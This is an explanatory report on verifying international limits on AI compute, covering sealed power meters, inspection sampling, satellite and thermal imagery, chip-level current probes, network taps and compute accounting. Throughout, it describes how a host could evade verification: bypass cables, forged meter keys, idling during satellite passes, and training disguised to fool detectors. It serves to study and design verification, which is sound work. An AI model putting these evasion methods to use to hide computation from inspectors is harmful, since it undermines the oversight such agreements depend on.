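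Even an accurate monitor covers only the pipe it is attached to. Younkin, March-Leuba and Garner say in *A Robust and Flexible Design for GCEP Unattended Online Enrichment Monitoring* that the monitor wouldn't directly detect an operator who isolated one cascade within a production unit and used it to make highly enriched uranium. Goldston and colleagues add that an operator could declare a whole unit offline for maintenance and rearrange its pipes. They calculate that a large plant with one of its eight units converted could produce about 17 significant quantities of weapons-grade uranium a month, each roughly enough for a bomb.

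### A power meter from design to inspection

Baker and colleagues propose similar protections for sensors in AI data centers. For a meter that measures the current in one rack's supply cable, for example, they suggest that all parties use the same design, keep it as simple as possible and publish it for everyone to examine. The host would then know everything about the meter except its secret signing key, which is also how much the IAEA assumes its own adversaries know.

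That key is a weak point. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who, in 2020, used a laptop to break an Intel security module that had a high security certification. If every meter had a different key, a host that stole one could forge only that meter's readings.

During manufacture, the host might bribe or pressure the supplier to make the meters read low, or the verifier might hide a radio transmitter in them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the host scan the devices, watch their assembly and take a random sample apart. The verifier would use suppliers it trusts and do similar checks. It should load the signing keys only after the host has finished inspecting the devices, since a host that learned a key could sign false readings. Tolk and colleagues also propose keeping equipment sealed during shipping and storage, when an adversary could alter it unnoticed.

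At installation, the signing electronics should go in the same sealed case as the current sensor, which would avoid hundreds of meters of conduit. The verifier should also measure voltage, because power depends on both current and voltage. If the host supplied a voltage figure that was 10% too low, the power reading would also be 10% too low. The case should enclose a length of cable so that nobody can route another conductor through the sensor or place a magnet beside it.

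The host can cut off the meter's electricity, so the meter needs a battery that lasts longer than an ordinary outage. The agreement should also say how long a gap in the readings can be before an inspector visits. Otherwise the host could fake a fault whenever it wanted to do undeclared work. Tolk and Zendel warn that an adversary who can read the data also learns when equipment has failed and can exploit the failure. A meter could conceal a failure by continuing to send encrypted messages of the usual size.

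The clock also affects the reading, because energy is power multiplied by time. If the host supplied the time and ran the clock 5% slow, the meter would record 5% too little energy. A quartz clock inside the sealed case might drift by 20 parts per million, or about 10 minutes a year, and inspectors could correct it on their visits. Each record could then contain

(energy total, time, record number, hash of the previous record)

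and a signature over all four. A missing record would leave a gap in the numbers, and a changed one would no longer match the hash in the next.

Stored data can be lost even when nobody can forge them. From February 2021, Iran let the IAEA's extra monitoring equipment keep running, but the recordings had to stay in Iran under seal. That June, an incident at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj damaged some of the equipment. Bloomberg (2021) reported that inspectors examined the remains of a destroyed camera and found its recording unit and storage medium missing. The agency could not recover the lost data.

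A data center's meter could reduce this risk by sending out a hash of its log every day while the readings stayed inside. The verifier could later use the hash to check that nobody had changed the log. If the host destroyed the log, the hash would prove that it had existed but wouldn't restore the readings, so the verifier would also need a second copy that the host couldn't access alone.

At inspection, the verifier opens a random sample of meters and compares others with a portable reference meter. If the host has altered a fraction f of the meters and the verifier opens n of them, the chance of finding at least one altered meter is about

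1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

assuming that opening an altered meter always reveals the change. With 1,000 meters, 50 of them altered, opening 60 gives a 95% chance. If the host altered only five, the chance falls to 26%. Random inspection is therefore much better at catching widespread tampering than a few altered meters. One meter per rack keeps the job manageable. Baker and colleagues say that monitoring every AI chip separately could take millions of devices, although fewer sensors would give less precise results.

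### What a signature can't prove

A valid signature proves that someone with the meter's key signed the number. If the key is still secret, the number came from that meter. But the meter may be on the wrong cable, or the rack may have a second cable that no meter measures. Someone could also have moved the rack's chips to another room.

To check for these problems, the verifier has to inspect the building, for example by tracing each cable from the rack back to the incoming supply. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing the IAEA's practice of design information verification, in which inspectors compare a plant with its declared plans, including during construction, to check for hidden rooms or pipes. In a data center, they would look for concealed server rooms and wiring. This is easiest before the walls and floors are closed up.

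Cameras can show somebody adding a cable or opening a meter between visits. They need their own seals and signed recordings, and must cover the places where a new cable could run. Baker and colleagues think a host might get around cameras and design checks, so they treat both as supplements to the main verification methods.

Surprise visits make it risky to leave a bypass cable in place. Suppose a host uses one for 90 days of the year and the verifier makes 12 visits on random days. The chance that at least one visit falls within those 90 days is about 97%. But if an inspector who visits on one of those days has only a 30% chance of finding the cable, the chance of discovery over the year is about 60%. The host could lower it further by delaying inspectors at the gate to give staff time to disconnect the cable.

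The verifier would also need a rule for maintenance. A host could declare a hall offline, let its meters fall to zero and run the chips from another supply, much as an enrichment plant could rearrange its pipes during a shutdown. Inspectors could visit some halls at random during these shutdowns. They could also seal the power connections and require notice before anyone opened them.

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could begin by counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. They could practice finding hidden cables in a retired data center. The IAEA and several governments are doing something similar for nuclear verification by turning a decommissioned enrichment plant at Capenhurst in Britain into a center for testing equipment and training people to use it, according to World Nuclear News'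 *IAEA Centre of Excellence launched at Capenhurst*.

None of this equipment can force a host to keep cooperating. In December 2002 North Korea cut the IAEA's seals and interfered with its surveillance equipment at Yongbyon, then announced that it would expel the remaining inspectors (Nautilus Institute, *The DPRK Enrichment Program*). In June 2022 Iran told the agency that it would remove the enrichment monitor at Natanz, along with cameras installed under the nuclear agreement. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) warned that an interruption of more than three to four weeks would require much stricter checks. By November 2026 inspectors had gone 17 months without access to the Iranian sites bombed in June 2025, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

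In these cases the agency knew it had lost access, which is better than trusting false readings. But it could no longer check what was happening at the sites it had been monitoring.

### The risks to the host

An honest host has good reason to be wary of a rival's equipment. Baker and colleagues warn that sensors could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. A sensor that clamps around a cable is safer than a meter wired into the supply, because it can't switch off the current.

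Disconnecting the sensors from the internet would stop the verifier from sending a hidden command to thousands of them at once. Georges Besse II uses a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction, so that malicious code can't reach the plant from the inspectors' system. However, a verifier can't use such a link to send a sensor a software update or a fresh challenge. Tolk and colleagues point out that remote access would save the IAEA maintenance visits, but it requires the inward connection that a cautious host would want to block.

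Limits on outgoing data protect large secrets well, but they hardly protect a password or an encryption key, which may be only a few dozen bytes long. Suppose 1,000 meters each send a two-byte reading every 10 minutes, or 288 kilobytes a day in total, not counting signatures. Secretly sending out a 200-gigabyte AI model would take about 1,900 years using all of that capacity, or a little over three years if each meter sent a reading every second.

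The readings may also be sensitive, because they can show when a company starts a large training run. The host will want to check that each message contains only what the agreement allows, which it can't do if the messages are encrypted. But if they are unencrypted, the host can adjust its declaration to fit them. As a compromise, the verifier could release each decryption key after the host has made its declaration. The host could then check old messages, although it would discover a leak only after it had happened.

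More confidentiality usually means slower detection:

| What leaves the building | How soon the verifier could notice a problem | What the host reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A reading every second | Seconds | The detailed pattern of its power use |
| An energy total every 10 minutes | Minutes | When large jobs start and stop |
| Only the result of an analysis done on site | Soon after the analysis | Very little, if the computer is secure |
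| Nothing until inspectors read the log each month | Up to a month | Very little outside the reading room |

On-site analysis looks like the best of these options, but both sides would have to trust the computer that did it. Reading logs in person requires less new technology, and host staff can accompany the inspectors, as they do in nuclear arms control. But with monthly visits, a host could do a month's undeclared work before the verifier learned of it. Weekly visits would cut that to a week's work, but the verifier would have to send inspectors about four times as often, and host staff would have to leave their work each time to escort them.

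## What can be observed without the host's instruments?

A host that refuses inspectors entry still can't easily hide a 100-megawatt building or the heat leaving its roof. Observations from outside the site need little or no permission, but they are coarse. A verifier needs instruments much closer to the chips to learn what they are computing.

| Observation | Who controls its path | What it reveals | Error | Time resolution | How a host might mislead it |
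|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical satellite image | A satellite company or another state | Buildings, cooling and power equipment | Capacity usually within a factor of 1.4 | Days or longer | Put cooling indoors or add dummy equipment |
| Thermal image | Whoever flies the satellite, aircraft or drone | Which equipment is running | Better for on or off than for megawatts | One moment per pass | Pause work during the pass |
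| Utility record | The utility | Energy bought from the grid | Small, for power that passes the meter | Minutes to a month | Generate power on site or control the utility |
| Meter on the incoming lines | Verifier | Total power and its rhythm | Small, for the lines it covers | Under a second | Add an unmetered supply or smooth the load |
| Heat in the cooling water | Verifier | Nearly all the power used, whatever its source | About 2.5% in the earlier rack example | Minutes | Send heat out by another route |
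| Noise | Verifier | Fan and pump activity | Unknown | Seconds | Run fans faster than necessary |
| Radio and magnetic emissions | Verifier | Possibly clock speed and kind of work | Unknown for a whole site | Microseconds or less | Shield the equipment or transmit a false signal |
| Current probe at one chip | Verifier | Kind of work | 97% correct in one test | Microseconds or less | Reshape the work |
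| Network tap | Verifier | Amount of traffic and some of its content | Exact count for the cables it covers | Each message | Use an unlisted cable or encrypt the data |

### Satellite and thermal images

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group estimates a data center's power from pictures of its cooling equipment. AI chips produce so much heat that this equipment usually stands outside or on the roof. In images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, an analyst can count the fans and then calculate

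IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to the servers and network. A Google building in Omaha had seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, which implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow in a permit document implied almost the same capacity.

Epoch AI's cooling model gave estimates between 77% and 118% of the other figures available for comparison. More generally, the group thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. When analysts applied their cooling-tower model to air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site, they got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious fans outside.

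These figures describe what a site could use, which may be far more than it is using. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz's objection that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. It accepts that optical images can't show what is indoors, but argues they are useful for checking construction and rough capacity. In its two case studies, at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis in the United States, company announcements didn't always match what was on the ground.

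Smaller sites are harder to find because they may occupy ordinary buildings. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI deliberately leaves out most older sites, so the missing capacity isn't necessarily hidden.

Thermal images can show whether equipment is running. In December 2025, the British company SatVu (2025) released a thermal satellite image, at 3.5-meter resolution, showing the cooling systems and substations of a bitcoin-mining data center in Texas. Developments Today's *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure* reports that the company's second satellite recorded reduced activity at an Indian refinery. Estimating megawatts from such images is harder because surface temperatures also depend on sun, wind and the material.

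A host that knows when a satellite will pass can idle its chips during the pass. Pausing for ten minutes a day would reduce its computing time by only 0.7%, although the pause would have to begin early enough for the cooling equipment to lose its heat. Drones and aircraft are less predictable, but another state can keep them out of its airspace.

### On-site generators and utility records

The best public example of thermal monitoring at an AI site comes from Memphis. According to Gas Outlook, Elon Musk's company xAI installed 35 temporary gas turbines there and applied for permits for 15. In April 2025 an environmental group commissioned a flight over the site, and its thermal images showed heat coming from 33 of them. Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* reports that in January 2026 a thermal drone recorded xAI running unpermitted turbines in Southaven, Mississippi,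 where the company had parked 27 of them at a site that supplies a nearby data center.

Grid records alone would have missed the electricity from these turbines. A utility's records are otherwise good evidence, because the utility keeps them for billing and has its own meters and staff. They show how much energy a site bought, as a monthly total or at intervals of a few minutes to an hour.

Fuel is harder to conceal than electricity. A diesel generator that secretly supplied 5 MW would produce 120 megawatt-hours a day and, at an assumed efficiency of 35%, burn about 34,000 liters of fuel, or roughly one road tanker. Gas can arrive by pipe without visible deliveries, so the verifier would also need the gas supplier's records or its own meter on the pipe.

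Batteries can change when a site draws power, but they can't reduce the total it draws. To run a hidden 5 MW load from a battery that returns 90% of the energy it stores, the site has to buy an average of about 5.6 MW. Its monthly bill would therefore rise even if its hourly pattern of use looked normal.

State ownership is a more serious weakness, because a host government that also owns the electricity company can falsify both the data center's readings and the utility's records with one order. National statistics would not expose the change, because 5 MW is 0.01% of the load on a 50-gigawatt grid, far less than the power lost in its wires. Supply records are better evidence when a private or foreign company keeps them and would refuse to falsify them.

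### What a meter at the fence can detect

The verifier could install its own meter on the incoming power lines, with the seals and signed readings that nuclear inspectors use. Besides measuring total power, a fast meter could detect the power cycle of AI training. About once a second, the chips go from drawing high power while they compute to drawing less while they exchange gradients.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated power readings. Its frequency drifts when chips overheat or one component slows the rest, so a test for a single fixed frequency soon loses it. Their detector cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping pieces and measures the strength of each frequency in every piece. It then scores the best path through them:

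score = (1/36) × max [Σ Lⱼ(kⱼ) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁|]

Here kⱼ is the path's frequency step in piece j, and Lⱼ measures how far that frequency stands above the typical level. The second sum penalizes jumps. A drifting rhythm scores well because the path can follow it, while random fluctuations rarely line up.

When the operator did not try to hide the training runs, the detector caught at least 96% of them, with a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second would almost completely cancel a one-second cycle, so ordinary billing data are useless for this test.

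With 288 windows a day, a 1% false-alarm rate would still mean about three false alarms daily. The researchers therefore combined the results over a whole day, which reduced the rate to about 0.1% per run.

They also tested eight ways of hiding training. The most successful varied the amount of work between gradient exchanges, and its strongest form hid training in 73% of the windows. After a day, the combined test still caught 87% of the runs disguised this way. In a small training experiment, the disguised run took 93% more computing to reach the same result.

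These detection rates depend on a simulation whose inference part hasn't been checked against measured traces. Other repetitive work could produce a similar rhythm, and a battery could smooth out the cycle before it reached the meter. The verifier could then put a meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, which would have to charge and discharge in time with the training.

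Some evidence from real servers also suggests that training and inference use power differently. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study in which training left only about 3% of the power allowance unused at its peaks, because the machines peaked together, while inference left about 21% unused.

### Heat, noise and emissions

Measuring the heat in the main cooling pipes can reveal power from a hidden cable or generator, to within the 2.5% error of the earlier rack example. A host could hide some of that power by sending its heat into a river or a neighboring building instead.

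Water deliveries offer a rough check on sites that cool by evaporation. Removing 100 MW of heat entirely by evaporation takes about 3,500 tonnes of water a day. The share of heat removed this way changes with the weather, though, and some cooling systems evaporate no water.

Microphones could pick up changes in fan speed, but a host can run its fans faster than necessary. Radio and magnetic emissions carry more information. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites experiments that recovered the structure of AI models from such emissions. An honest host would have reason to worry about an antenna that could reveal the structure of its models.

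A more limited use would be to measure a chip's clock speed. A circuit radiates at the frequency at which it switches and at multiples of that frequency, so an antenna beside the rack might detect it. In their A100 experiments, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that repeating the declared work on trusted hardware could lower the limit on hidden work from 116% of a machine's capacity to 34% if the verifier knew the clock speed, but that the limit would stay at about 100% otherwise. They leave the antenna and other physical sensors to future research.

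### Current probes on individual chips

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a coil, which senses the magnetic field of a changing current, around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples covering 17 language models and 25 other activities, including idling.

The classifier first separated AI work from other work on the chip, then training from inference. It was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data. Most of the useful signal was below 20 kilohertz, and keeping only one in every 256 measurements hardly changed the results, so a verifier might be able to use a slower probe.

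Training was recognizable mainly from the optimizer update, the step that changes the model's parameters. Memory speed limits this step more than arithmetic does, and the chip's power draw dips briefly during it.

The researchers then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. When they tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three, it detected at least 99% of the samples for three of the disguises. Detection fell to between 48% and 88% for the disguise that mixed ordinary inference with small updates to a fraction of the model, but adding a rule for detecting the power dip raised it to at least 98%.

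These classifiers may not transfer well to other workloads. Kimpson tested two published classifiers, both by Gargiulo and Kulp, on a separate set of H200 recordings. One missed every window of the hardest-to-detect hidden training. The other detected it but also classified all prompt processing, an ordinary part of inference, as training.

Kimpson's own detector learned only the declared work, so an alarm means only that the chip is doing something undeclared, such as a scientific calculation. The reference recording also has to cover several days. In one check that used a short recording from a single day, the detector raised false alarms on 29% of declared text generation from other days.

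| Experiment | Signal and conditions | Main result | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current, one H200, 17 models | 97% accuracy | 48–88% for the hardest disguise without the added rule |
| Kimpson | Current, one H200, one small model | All 188 hidden episodes detected | Training in the reference recording |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data-center power | At least 96% detected | 13% of runs with the strongest disguise escape after a day |
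| Rahman and Tajdari | The chips' own telemetry, nine GPU types | 98.2% accuracy | 43% for the hardest disguise, and the host can forge the readings |

The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the two could grow more alike, and that inference is becoming a more important source of AI capability. A treaty that limited only training might then leave dangerous work unrestricted, even if every classifier worked.

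### Network taps

A tap on an optical cable can be a passive splitter, which sends a fixed share of the light to the verifier's recorder and adds nothing to the host's traffic. The verifier could place taps where cables leave the site, between servers, or, with redesigned hardware, between chips.

Taps at the site boundary are the easiest to install, because fewer cables cross it. They could show whether several data centers are training a model together. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with only about 5,000 chips each might jointly carry out a large run. Even if the sites exchanged gradients only once an hour, the volume of traffic alone would distinguish training from inference, as in the earlier bandwidth example. A boundary tap would miss training that stayed inside one site.

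Taps between servers can reveal more of that training. The verifier can also compare the tapped traffic with its power meter readings, because traffic should rise during the part of each training cycle when power falls. Meaningless traffic could obscure this pattern. None of the four experiments in the table used taps, so their accuracy figures don't show how well traffic would identify training.

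A tap counts all the traffic on its own cable, but the host could move data over an unlisted cable, over a wireless link or on a drive. The verifier therefore has to inspect for other routes.

### Three ways to account for computing

Even accurate power readings don't show how much a chip computed. Baker and colleagues point out that utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that goes to useful operations, can range from below 1% to around 90%. A chip that peaks at 10¹⁵ operations per second might therefore perform 10¹³ useful ones or 9 × 10¹⁴.

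The energy used per operation also varies. In the A100 experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, one joule could power about 1.3 trillion of the least energy-intensive operations or 50 billion of the most energy-intensive.

Baker and colleagues propose three ways to compare a site's total computing with its declared work. Two of them depend on how much calculation a chip repeats. Model operations are the calculations a model's mathematics requires. Hardware operations also include repeated calculations, because recalculating a value can be quicker than fetching it from memory. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak speed used for model operations, and hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) is the share used for hardware operations.

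**Option A: assume efficient work.** The verifier counts the hours that the chips were active and calculates how many of them the declared work should have needed:

chip-hours explained = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × MFU)

If a chip can perform 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour and the verifier assumes an MFU of 50%, a declared job of 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations accounts for 4 million chip-hours. If the host's programs achieved only 40%, the job took 5 million chip-hours, and an honest host would seem to have a million unexplained chip-hours. If they achieved 60%, the job took 3.3 million, and the host could hide about 700,000 chip-hours of other work. The verifier therefore has to choose a high MFU and may need to help honest hosts reach it.

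**Option B: estimate operations from physical measurements.** The verifier estimates the total from power readings and the chips' energy efficiency:

total hardware operations = ∫ power × operations per joule dt

It then compares this total with

hardware operations explained = declared model operations × (HFU ÷ MFU)

The most cautious choice is to set the ratio HFU ÷ MFU to 1, which allows no repeated calculations. A training run with 6 × 10²⁴ model operations and a true ratio of 1.33 would then appear to have performed 2 × 10²⁴ extra operations. If the verifier allowed a ratio of 1.33, a host that avoided repeats could hide about that many operations. An agreement could limit the ratio, but this would make training less efficient. Inference normally has a ratio of 1, so the method suits inference better than training.

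A host could also cheat by exploiting differences in servers' energy efficiency. Baker and colleagues imagine two servers. For the same energy, the first can do 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and the second can do 200 of job A or 100 of job B. The host could claim that each server did 100 operations of the job it does less efficiently, when each really did 200 of the other job. The verifier can prevent this by requiring the host to assign each job to the server that does it more efficiently.

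**Option C: match physical signatures.** The verifier counts a chip-hour as explained only if its readings match those expected from work it has verified:

chip-hours explained = chip-hours with an expected signature

The signature could be a pattern of power, traffic or both. With this option, the verifier doesn't need to convert energy into operations, but a host might find a way to finish the declared work sooner while keeping the same signature. Kimpson's H200 experiment is a small test of the matching step and does not cover this kind of cheating.

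The options can partly support one another. For example, a program that exceeded the MFU assumed in option A might have an unexpected signature under option C. But options A and B conflict for training, because the cautious assumption for A is that MFU is as high as possible, while for B it is that the chips repeat nothing.

### What a 5% gap could hide

At a 100 MW site, a 5% gap between measured and explained power is 5 MW. If each chip uses 1.4 kW, including its share of cooling and other equipment, that is enough for about 3,600 chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, 90 days gives

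3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

The same calculation shows what other errors would allow:

| Error at a 100 MW site | Power | Chips | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, for a good electricity meter | 0.5 MW | 360 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 2.5%, for the cooling measurements | 2.5 MW | 1,800 | 5.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 5% | 5 MW | 3,600 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 40%, for a satellite estimate that is off by a factor of 1.4 | 40 MW | 29,000 | 8.9 × 10²⁵ |

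Current chips can do more computation with the same power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 237 MW of IT power and the computing capacity of 199,000 NVIDIA H100s. With the 20% overhead that Epoch AI usually assumes for Google, 5 MW entering the site boundary would power the equivalent of about 3,500 H100s. At 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, they would perform about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. Part of the increase over the first example comes from counting 8-bit operations, which are simpler.

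Epoch AI expects the site to have the equivalent of 904,000 H100s on 395 MW by late 2028. The host could then hide about 5.9 × 10²⁵ operations within the same 5 MW, so a fixed percentage error becomes more dangerous as chips improve.

From 2023 until January 2025, the United States required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. At today's Omaha efficiency, a single 5 MW gap would take about 14 months to reach that level. Five such gaps could reach it in 90 days if the sites could train together.

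Epoch AI's *introducing the frontier data centers hub* projected that, if trends continued, the largest training run two years later could use the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100s, roughly 700 times what the gap could support. A verifier looking for a rival's largest project can therefore tolerate a 5% error, but one looking for smaller specialized models may not be able to.

A better power meter wouldn't reveal all hidden work by itself, because the 5.9% limit on hidden work that Kimpson and colleagues calculated already assumes a perfect power reading. They didn't extend the result to whole sites. If it applied to a site with 71,000 chips, the hidden work could equal the full capacity of about 4,200 of them.

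### Which observations work best together?

The monitoring channels with the fewest shared control points probably include a verifier-owned meter on the incoming power lines and thermal images from a satellite that the host doesn't control. The meter measures the declared supply, and the images may reveal generators or buildings that the meter doesn't cover. The host would have to use different methods to fake the two readings. A utility's records provide a third source if the host doesn't control the utility.

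All of these can miss hidden work that uses no more power than the declared work would. Detecting it requires current probes or network taps, together with repeated samples of the declared work. If the verifier uses both probes and taps, the two need separate suppliers, inspection teams and analysis computers.

Staff reports are the most independent source because they don't rely on any instrument. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, and that a worker who knows of no violation may know something that contradicts the host's declaration. An electrician might mention a power cable that isn't on the plans, or a technician might report a different number of racks than the host declared.

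Reporting has to be safe for people whose computers and movements the host may be watching. Encrypted messages offer them little protection, so Baker and colleagues suggest private meetings in a building that the verifier secures. The agreement would require the host to send relevant employees there regularly, so that a visit wouldn't identify anyone as an informant.

A report may be mistaken or malicious, but the verifier can use it to decide where to look. If a worker describes a generator behind one of the halls, the next thermal image may show whether it is running, and inspectors can trace its cables.
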